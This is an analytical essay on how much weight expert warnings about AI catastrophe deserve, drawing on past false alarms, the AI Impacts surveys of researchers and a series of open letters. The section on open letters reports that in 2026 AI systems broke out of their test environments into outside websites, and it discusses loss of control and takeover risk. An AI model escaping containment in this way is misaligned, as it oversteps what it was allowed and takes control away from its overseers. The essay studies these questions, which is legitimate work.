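Warnings backed by prominent scientists can still be wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich of Stanford University opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many scientists shared his alarm about population growth. There were terrible famines that decade, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted, partly because new crop varieties raised harvests. Ehrlich was an established scientist, but he studied butterflies, and his forecast depended on what plant breeders and farmers could achieve.

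A clearer example is a case in which the right specialists all agreed. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The virus resembled the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. According to Hansen and Tickner in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, the warning gained support because it fitted popular theories that major epidemics came every eleven years and that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years, and because no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

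President Ford met the country's leading influenza and public health experts in March, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate the entire population. The expected epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme, following reports that linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December, officials had received 107 reports of the syndrome, including six deaths.

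The unanimity was weaker evidence than it looked. Many of the scientists at the meeting felt that Ford had already decided and the discussion was a formality. Earlier that month, a member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. The scientists running the programme also knew that British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and that four had developed minor symptoms and none had developed anything worse.

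Even so, Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious that the decision was wrong, given what people knew and how many might have died. A one-in-ten chance of a pandemic could justify a vaccination programme, even though no pandemic would follow nine times out of ten. The events of the 1970s showed that Ehrlich was wrong much more decisively than the absence of a pandemic in the winter of 1976 showed that the experts were, because he had predicted an outcome and they had endorsed a precaution against a risk.

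### Counting false alarms

The largest collection of past warnings is probably the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume, published in 2001, traced fourteen hazards back to the earliest credible signs of harm, which came in 1896 for radiation and 1898 for asbestos. In all fourteen cases, people had ignored a warning that turned out to be right. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none of the replies suitable.

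The European Environment Agency acknowledged this gap, and Hansen and Tickner wrote their chapter for the second volume to fill it. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that someone had called a regulatory false alarm. Most of these came from a few authors critical of regulation. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later science had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

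| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| Real risk | 28 |
| Alarm raised, but regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of American corn. Hansen and Tickner conclude that "fear of false positives is misplaced", but the share of false alarms depends heavily on how they are defined. Only 32 cases count as clearly real or clearly false, and four of those (13%) were false. If all the undecided and unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 47 out of 75, or 63%. That assumption is extreme, and the true share is probably well below 63%, but a range from 13% to 63% is too wide to serve as a base rate.

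The definition also excludes the cases that matter most here, false warnings that leading experts refused to back. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study of 12 children that suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Health agencies rejected the warning and kept recommending the vaccine, and large studies later found no link. Hansen and Tickner do not count this as a false alarm because no regulator acted on it.

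A warning has usually won over some experts by the time it leads to regulation. The collection therefore includes few warnings that never won over any experts, and it does not systematically record who supported each one at the time. It is evidence against the view that every health scare is baseless, but we can't use it to estimate how much less likely a warning is to be true when eminent experts have not backed it.

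### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke and R.P. Eddy examine neglected warnings in *Warnings* (2017). Clarke, a former White House counter-terrorism chief, had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 2001. He and Eddy call someone whose correct warning is ignored a Cassandra, after the prophetess in Greek myth. According to Big Think, their Cassandras are always experts with strong data whom other experts dismiss, and the pair found past examples by searching through history.

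Clarke told Big Think that a warning can fail because of the person giving it, the decision maker who hears it, the nature of the issue or the critics. The book sets out several criteria for each, then applies them to disasters that have not happened, including an AI catastrophe with Yudkowsky as the possible Cassandra.

At an event reported by MIT News, Clarke said that decision makers respond to a warning by asking, "Who else believes you?", which was essentially Karnofsky's question about the Singularity Institute. Clarke also described a "first occurrence syndrome", in which people ignore a danger because nothing like it has happened before. This would help explain why experts were slow to take an AI catastrophe seriously. By contrast, experts were quick to believe in a swine flu pandemic that resembled the one of 1918. If experts endorse familiar dangers more readily than unfamiliar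 ones, their silence about an unprecedented danger is weaker evidence against it. But people also resist false warnings of unprecedented dangers, so the syndrome is no reason to believe a warning.

Clarke's Cassandras often say that they asked other experts to find a mistake in their data and that nobody could. Willingness to be tested is a good quality in anyone who gives a warning, but plenty of cranks also challenge others to prove them wrong. It is also a poor guide to the cases here. It would have favoured Drexler, who published his designs and argued with his critics in public, over Szilard, who kept his idea secret for years, even though events have not borne out Drexler's warning.

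Testing a criterion for recognising good warnings requires applying it to people who were wrong, not only to those who were right, and seeing how many of them meet it. In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor found that only small parts of Clarke and Eddy's book try to explain how to recognise valuable warnings. The reviewer thought the two were better than average at choosing which warnings to investigate, but was not convinced that they had explained how they did it.

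In *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke goes further and says that the experts in his and Eddy's case studies of future disasters are "very likely to be right". The past cases cannot justify that confidence, because Clarke and Eddy selected warnings that had already proved right. Their chapters on the future are a better test, because they chose those warnings before knowing the outcomes. But there are only a few, and some could take decades to settle.

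### What an observer could have seen at the time

Without a usable base rate, an observer has to examine the particular warning. A few cases picked for their fame can't establish rules for this, and hindsight makes the right clues look more obvious than they were. But the cases do suggest questions that someone could have asked before the outcome was known.

One way to assess such warnings is to check whether anybody had tested the disputed step. A small test of the swine flu virus on six British volunteers produced evidence against the experts' unanimous view of how dangerous it was. In 1939, measurements of the neutrons released by fission were better evidence about Szilard's chain reaction than Rutherford's reputation was. Nobody had been able to run the relevant test for BSE on people, so "no evidence" meant very little. Nobody had built a replicator either, so an observer had to judge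 Drexler's and Smalley's chemistry.

Whether the critics addressed the actual warning also matters. Rutherford was referring to reactions already known, and the scientists who reassured the public about BSE were relying on evidence from a sheep disease. Smalley addressed the warning more directly, although Drexler denied holding the view Smalley attacked.

Modest versions of a warning often proved more accurate than extreme ones. BSE did infect people, but not on the scale Lacey feared, and population growth did strain food supplies, but it did not starve hundreds of millions of people in a decade. This pattern does not always hold, since Szilard correctly predicted a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any that then existed.

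## What do AI researchers say when surveyed?

History gives no usable rate at which unbacked warnings come true, but an observer can at least ask today's AI researchers what they think of the danger instead of inferring it from their silence. In an anonymous survey, researchers who are worried can say so without looking unserious to colleagues, and those who think the whole subject is nonsense can say that too. Most respondents are not prominent, and an anonymous answer isn't an endorsement because nobody puts their name to it. But people who look for endorsements usually want to know what the experts believe, and a survey is a more direct way to find out.

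Alexander Kruel, who had wondered in 2010 why researchers such as Minsky kept quiet, made an early attempt to collect researchers' views in 2011 and 2012. He asked AI researchers a few questions, including when they expected human-level AI and how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, and published the replies on Less Wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, said the chance of extinction soon after human-level AI might be 5% or might be 50%, and doubted that anyone had a good estimate. Others put the risk at or near zero. So among the researchers who had kept quiet, some were worried and others dismissed the risk. But Kruel chose whom to ask, and people replied under their own names, so the interviews can't show how common either opinion was.

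### Etzioni's poll of 2016

In September 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in MIT Technology Review that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. His evidence was a poll of Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who are chosen for their contributions to the field over many years.

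According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent 193 of its Fellows a single anonymous question in March 2016. The question used Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% chose "never".

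Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon. On that reading, 92.5% of the Fellows saw nothing to worry about.

One of those Fellows was Stuart Russell, who had answered "more than 25 years" and was worried. In a reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat to humanity. Bostrom thought that expert surveys gave too little weight to late dates, so Etzioni's method would have counted him as unworried too. Dafoe and Russell added that the same figures could have supported the headline that 75% of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

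Knowing when a Fellow expects superintelligence isn't enough to know how risky they think it is, because the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is the chance that it ever arrives multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it does. Two Fellows could both tick "more than 25 years" and both be 90% sure that superintelligence will come eventually. If one puts the chance of catastrophe after that at 40% and the other at 1%, their overall estimates are 36% and 0.9%. We can infer much about a Fellow's view of the risk only if they answered "never", and three quarters of the Fellows did not choose that answer.

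Timing does matter to one part of the general claim, that the risk deserves work now. Someone could accept that superintelligence will be dangerous and still think the work can wait. Dafoe and Russell replied that by this logic we should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. Their comparison supports starting now if preparation takes decades, which is also disputed.

They also cited Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which did ask about harm. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This is much better evidence than a date, but "on balance bad" includes outcomes far short of catastrophe, so the figure doesn't show that half of the respondents feared extinction.

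In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said his article had offered unique data and that the two sides still differed on many details, but he did not defend inferring low risk from the late dates that experts gave for superintelligence.

### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, where Katja Grace has led four rounds since 2016. Her team writes to every researcher it can reach who has recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 the team added three more conferences and a journal.

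The main question about catastrophe in the survey series is how likely it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Respondents also estimate the arrival date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table combines respondent numbers from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026) with dates from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

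| Survey | Respondents | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The 2016 extinction figure is the median chance respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, with human extinction as the example, so it is not quite comparable with the other figures.

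The fourth survey took place in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio reports a mean answer of 18.3% to the main extinction question. Of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions of that question, 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

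Opinion moved less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a modest share of respondents change their answers. The mean, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports as 16.2% in 2023, barely moved.

Many researchers who see a chance of extinction still think a good future is more likely than a bad one. In 2023, 68% thought HLMI was more likely to have good results than bad ones, but nearly half of this group gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, according to AI Impacts' summary. Researchers also disagree on what to do about the danger. When the 2024 survey asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and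 29% the current one.

These answers are almost two years old, and much has happened in AI since then. More recently, Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% found it somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample is small and the poll came during a wave of public alarm, but the mix of hope and fear is much like the one AI Impacts found.

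### Who replies

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not complete the survey. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, the results overstate how worried AI researchers are overall.

Grace answered this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), which mostly concerns the 2023 survey and its 15% response rate. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people who ignored it could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit over the extinction questions. Her team paid respondents to attract people without a special interest in the subject. She also cites a review of 199 surveys which suggests that a response rate of around 10% is normal for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

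Her best evidence comes from the respondents least likely to have taken part out of concern. The survey asked how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% chose the highest answer, that it had been a particular interest. Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of extinction or a similar outcome was still 5%. AI safety enthusiasts therefore cannot be the reason the median was so high.

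The team also compared respondents with people who had not replied. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often, but those who did gave higher chances of extinction. These biases shift the results in different directions, and neither is large enough to explain them. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its sample.

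Grace acknowledges that some researchers may avoid the survey because of their opinions. She knows of a few cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested that such researchers might make up about 10% of those who do not reply, though she thinks this unlikely.

In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, Paul Christiano worked out how much a strong response bias would matter. About 40% of respondents that year had given at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the rest, the true share would be only about 20%. The same assumption would cut the 2024 figure from 51% to about 26%, so a quarter of the profession would still see at least a 10% chance. With an overall response rate of 10%, about 20% of worried researchers and fewer than 7% of the others would have replied, which is a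 very large difference for an invitation that doesn't mention risk.

Before a public event at Harvard, the self-selected audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, three times the mean among AI researchers in 2023. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Harvard question was worded slightly differently and people chose from ranges instead of writing a number. But if people like these had dominated the AI Impacts sample, its median would hardly have been as low as 5%.

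### Answers to unfamiliar questions

Grace's check on unengaged respondents shows that worried enthusiasts did not produce the 5% median, since people who had thought "very little" about the subject gave the same answer. But those people's estimates may be unreliable. The survey's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." Someone who fits that description may have invented a probability on the spot, or written 5% to mean "very unlikely" without distinguishing it from one in ten thousand.

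Estimates of timing can change greatly with the wording of the question. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when all occupations would become fully automatable. The questions are very similar, since a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Yet Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) found that respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the first milestone by 2047 and the second by 2116. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey. Respondents asked about occupations may think of priests and politicians, jobs that people might want humans to keep doing, but nobody has fully explained a difference this large.

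Some of the other answers don't fit together either. Respondents in 2023 gave only about a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI arrives. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *AI Impacts Survey* that this makes no sense, because HLMI by definition already beats people at everything. A respondent could reply that "better" is not "vastly better", but Mowshowitz is right that many of the answers look like separate guesses rather than parts of a considered view.

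The answers about extinction are more consistent. Grace's team randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the main question. One left the cause open, one specified that humans had lost control of AI, and one set a limit of 100 years. The team also asked everyone about extremely bad outcomes in general. In 2023 the median answer was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

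That consistency does not answer an objection from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who told Scientific American that framing questions in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). All four questions mention extinction, so comparing them cannot show how people would answer if it were not mentioned. Grace points out that half of the respondents were asked about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. That would remind them of other problems, but it would not stop them from treating extinction as a possibility worth estimating.

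A survey published in 2025 by a team led by Cian O'Donovan of University College London got a very different result. More than 4,000 AI researchers responded, and when asked to describe their concerns in their own words, only 3% named existential risk as their main one, according to Portfolio. O'Donovan and his colleagues concluded that policymakers and researchers should work on the risks that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

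AI Impacts criticises the methods of that survey, which had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires. Grace was defending a rival survey, but a 4% response rate is a reason for caution. Even if the 3% figure is accurate, it does not contradict her results. A researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the main concern, because misinformation is already happening. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

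The difference between the two surveys helps explain why so few endorsements appeared without prompting. If half of AI researchers put the chance of disaster at 10% or more when asked, but only 3% raise it first, someone who waits for researchers to volunteer their concern will greatly underestimate it. A sceptic can answer that asking the question creates much of the concern. Both explanations are probably partly true, and the surveys can't separate them because they used different samples as well as different questions.

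### What familiarity does to opinion

Many respondents may be guessing, and Field's 2025 survey suggests that they would become more worried if they learned more, since those who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* summarises another of his findings, that experts fall into two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool and gives a low probability of doom, while the other sees it as an uncontrollable agent and gives a high one. Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute had a similar disagreement in 2012.

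Field's result seems to conflict with Grace's finding that researchers who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else. Part of the explanation may be that a median doesn't reflect differences at the extremes. The two surveys also measured different things, because someone can think a great deal about the social effects of AI without hearing of instrumental convergence. Field also included people who work on AI safety, who know its vocabulary and mostly chose the job because they were worried. In such a small sample, a modest number of them could produce much of the pattern he found.

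The survey also can't show whether learning the arguments makes researchers worry. A better test would be to present the case for AI risk to researchers who had never seen it and record whether they changed their minds. Vael Gates's interviews with around 100 researchers came closer to this than a questionnaire can. According to Field, Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field to more philosophical writing. Some researchers who found the case unconvincing may therefore have been reacting to how it was written.

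### The 10% headline

In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, one version of the extinction question asked about losing control of AI. Fewer than 200 people answered it, and their median estimate was 10%. The version that left the cause open had a median of 5%. By 2023, the 10% figure had spread as a claim that half of AI researchers believed there was at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected to this use of the figure. It described only half of the people who answered that one version, and only a minority of the researchers contacted had replied to the survey.

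Few people saw that version because AI Impacts divided its respondents among several versions at random. The smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, but the random assignment keeps it an unbiased estimate for everyone who took the survey. Mitchell's criticism of the choice of figure was stronger. Campaigners had presented the highest of the available medians as the view of the whole profession. They also tended to drop the words about disempowerment, which cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control.

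The headline is more accurate since the 2024 survey, in which 51% of respondents, across all versions of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median for the version of the question that leaves the cause open is now 10%. It is still wrong to say that researchers as a group believe the chance is 10%, because their answers vary so widely.

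Loose wording causes similar trouble with other surveys. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. They judged that 18 of these had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years under business as usual. But a catastrophe in that study could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and a single large hurricane can cause losses of that size. A newspaper that reported this result beside the AI Impacts result could easily lead readers to think both were about extinction.

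### Support for the general claim and the strong claim

The surveys show that many AI researchers accept something close to the general claim. Half of the respondents in 2024 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher, which is a serious risk by any ordinary standard. In the same survey, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, which bears on whether the risk deserves work now, although such research also covers less dramatic problems. Even with the bias in Christiano's example, the worried share would be far too large to dismiss as a fringe. People had often assumed that nobody who worked in AI was worried, which would have been a good reason for the public to relax. Grace thinks the results are valuable mainly because they show that this assumption was false.

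These surveys are weaker evidence that the general claim is true. A respondent who has hardly thought about the subject may give about the same number whether or not the danger is real. Adding a thousand such answers makes the average more precise but doesn't make it better evidence about the danger.

The strong claim has much less support. In 2024 only 26% of respondents put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 25% or higher, so at most 26% thought it more likely than not. But that question covered all future AI, while the strong claim is about what would happen if someone built AI far more capable than humans. A researcher who doubts that anyone will ever build such AI could accept the strong claim and still give a low number. The 2023 question about HLMI largely avoids this problem because it asked respondents to suppose that such machines exist. In that survey, 68% thought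 good results more likely than bad ones, so they cannot have expected catastrophe. But some of them may have thought catastrophe was the default and expected people to prevent it, so these figures are only a rough guide to how many researchers reject the strong claim.

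## Which prominent experts now endorse AI risk claims, and what have they endorsed?

An anonymous survey can show how many AI researchers are worried, but not what any particular eminent researcher thinks. Many of the best-known researchers have signed open letters about AI since 2015. In several of these letters, the signatories did not affirm a warning of catastrophe, though people often cite the letters together as expert warnings of one.

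### What the signatories agreed to

The first letter signed by many famous people was the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which followed the conference in Puerto Rico. Its signatories recommended research on making AI systems do what people want, and mentioned danger only as "potential pitfalls". Hinton, Bengio and Etzioni signed it. So did LeCun, who rejects the general claim, and Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy, who think catastrophe is almost certain. If people are equally willing to sign a letter whatever they think of the danger, their signatures are not evidence about it.

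The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, were much more specific. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it at its release. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Nobody who thinks the risk is negligible could honestly sign the statement, so it supports the general claim. But the signatories gave no probability, and a researcher who puts the risk at 1% could sign as readily as one who puts it at 90%.

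Signing a call for a ban can commit an expert to a weaker claim about the danger than signing that sentence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed, and AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) also names Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. According to BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, the concerns in the preamble range from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, so someone who fears only for jobs could sign. An expert who takes extinction seriously might also refuse because they think a ban would fail, so a missing signature here is poor evidence that an expert doubts the risk.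 A month earlier, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa had announced a similar appeal at the United Nations. Newser's *Nobel Laureates Demand 'Red Lines' on AI* reports that its supporters asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026.

Counting Nobel laureates can also mislead. Sixteen of them signed the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* in July 2026, but that statement is about the economy. The only risk mentioned in the passage AP quotes is large-scale job displacement.

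Two weeks later, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI development. They also agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing beyond people's ability to understand or control it. This comes close to the general claim, but they did not say that the result could be a catastrophe. CNN's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that they had urged the government to slow AI down, but they had asked only for support in developing the tools to do so.

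Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks. Nate Soares of MIRI was less satisfied. He says experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that the signatories turned this into the remark that a good outcome is "not guaranteed". Comments left by some signatories show how widely their views differ. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on its first day. In it, one Anthropic employee does not believe the current pace of development is dangerous yet, while another calls the industry's attempt to build things smarter than humans "insane and suicidal".

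The most detailed endorsement is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), written by 22 people including Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and colleagues examine whether automating AI research could set off the intelligence explosion that Good described. The answer depends partly on the returns to research effort. If these are above 1, growth in the automated workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If those held after full automation and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would be ten times faster within about 18 months.

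They warn that people could then lose control of AI, with extinction as the most extreme outcome. They also call the evidence preliminary, say that a shortage of computing power for experiments might prevent the acceleration, and give no probability of catastrophe. Their paper supports the general claim, and readers can check the premises it sets out. But some of the 22 authors will know particular parts of the argument much better than others do.

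In October 2026 Hinton and Bengio joined more than 200 AI and cybersecurity experts in another open letter, after AI systems broke out of their test environments and into outside websites. According to 聯合新聞網's *諾貝爾獎得主等專家籲採取行動 防失控AI威脅基礎設施*, a Taiwanese version of an AFP report, the experts asked developers to physically disconnect models with hacking abilities from the internet. They warned of worse damage to critical infrastructure if nothing changed.

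| Text | Danger the signatories affirm | What they want | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2015 | "Potential pitfalls" | Research | Policy only |
| Center for AI Safety statement, May 2023 | Extinction | Global priority for reducing the risk | General claim |
| Superintelligence Statement, October 2025 | None in the call itself | A conditional ban | Policy only |
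| "We Must Act Now", July 2026 | Large-scale job losses | Economic preparation | Policy only |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | AI that people cannot understand or control | Tools for slowing development | Policy and part of the general claim |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Loss of control, at the extreme extinction | Reporting, constraints and preparation | General claim |
| Open letter on containment, October 2026 | Damage to critical infrastructure | Isolated testing and an international body | Policy only |

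None of these texts supports the strong claim or an organisational claim. Hinton signed the 2015 letter, as did several MIRI staff, but he was not recommending their research.

### Hinton and Bengio

Hinton's change of mind was smaller than it looked. In November 2015, *The New Yorker* reported a conversation in which he was already pessimistic about controlling a superhuman AI, saying that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he did not expect such an AI before 2070.

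When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told *The New York Times* that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. One reason he gave that spring was that digital systems might be better learners than brains. Thousands of copies of a model can each be trained on different data and then share everything they learn by copying the strengths of their connections, whereas people have to explain things to each other in words. He was also struck that language models held far more general knowledge than any person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain.

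Hinton usually puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. In 2024 he explained that his own impression was above 50%, and that he gave the lower range because other people he knew were less worried. Averaging his 10–20% with those people's estimates therefore counts their views twice.

Bengio's views changed more. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that researchers had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that he and others now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. The performance of ChatGPT and the models that followed it changed his mind. In an essay that August, he added that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work might do great harm. If he is right, experts have another reason to avoid the subject, whether or not the danger is real. His evidence was mainly his own experience, which may not be typical.

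Both men say they changed their minds because of systems that anyone could try. Someone who had already become more worried after using ChatGPT should give their announcements somewhat less weight, since part of the evidence is the same. The announcements still add something, because both men understood better than most people how such systems work and how surprising the results were.

### Praise for a book

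The strong claim has had fewer eminent supporters. Yudkowsky and Soares collected endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* from people including a Nobel laureate, a retired general and an actor, but not all of the endorsers agreed with the book's title.

Ben Bernanke, the Nobel-winning economist and former chair of the US Federal Reserve, recommended the book as a clear and compelling account of the risks that highly advanced AI could pose. His recommendation praises the book and supports the general claim that such AI could pose risks. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the risks very real and said that both sceptics and believers needed to understand the argument. The actor Stephen Fry called it the most important book he had read for years.

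Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy specialist who had worked in the Obama White House, came closest to affirming the strong claim. He said the book made a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was sceptical that current AI development would lead to extinction, though he allowed that his scepticism might be a failure of imagination. He thought the book's policy proposals deserved serious consideration. A count of the book's endorsers would include Shanahan even though he doubted its thesis.

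Book endorsements are also a poor sample of opinion, because publishers ask people they expect to be friendly and don't print the refusals. These five endorsers can judge whether a book is clear, and some know how governments handle dangerous technology, but the book's central argument, about what goals a trained AI system would acquire, is outside their expertise.

### Eminent researchers who disagree

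LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for their work on deep learning. People often call him an AI sceptic, a label that covers two separate doubts. He thinks large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, will not lead to human-level intelligence because they lack a proper understanding of the physical world and cannot plan well. He also thinks more capable systems need not be dangerous, since intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and engineers can build in goals and limits.

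Progress in language models counts against his first doubt but has little bearing on the second. LeCun signed "We Must Act Now", according to The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see*, and its signatories agreed that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". So he is unlikely to be rejecting the general claim because he expects AI to stay weak.

He did not sign the October 2026 letter on containment. TVN24's *Apel w sprawie AI. Pionierzy chcą nowego organu* reports his view that the recent incidents resulted mainly from engineering errors, not from an existential threat. He may well be right about the incidents. But Hinton and Bengio think an engineering error in a much more capable system is one way a catastrophe could happen, so his objection holds only if engineers can find and correct such errors in time.

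Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He was doubting that the danger was near, and Hinton also thought then that superhuman AI was a long way off. In 2023 Ng doubted the danger itself, saying that he could not see how AI would lead to human extinction. He also described asking GPT-4 to kill everyone and failing to get it to do so. His experiment was a fair reply to anyone who feared GPT-4, but the general claim about AI risk concerns more advanced systems.

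Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award with Andrew Barto for their work on reinforcement learning, disagrees for a different reason. He expects AI to surpass people, and in 2023 he argued that humanity should prepare for AI to succeed it and should not resist. Many people who fear AI would call that outcome a catastrophe, so his dissent is no reason to think it unlikely.

### Signatures without denominators

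A signature count, like a book about vindicated outsiders, doesn't show how many people could have been on the list but are not. Mowshowitz quotes a rough attempt by Andrew Trask to supply that number for "Pacing the Frontier". Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by the number of employees LinkedIn showed for it.

| Company | Share of employees who had signed | Signatures on 28 July 2026 | Employees |
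|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

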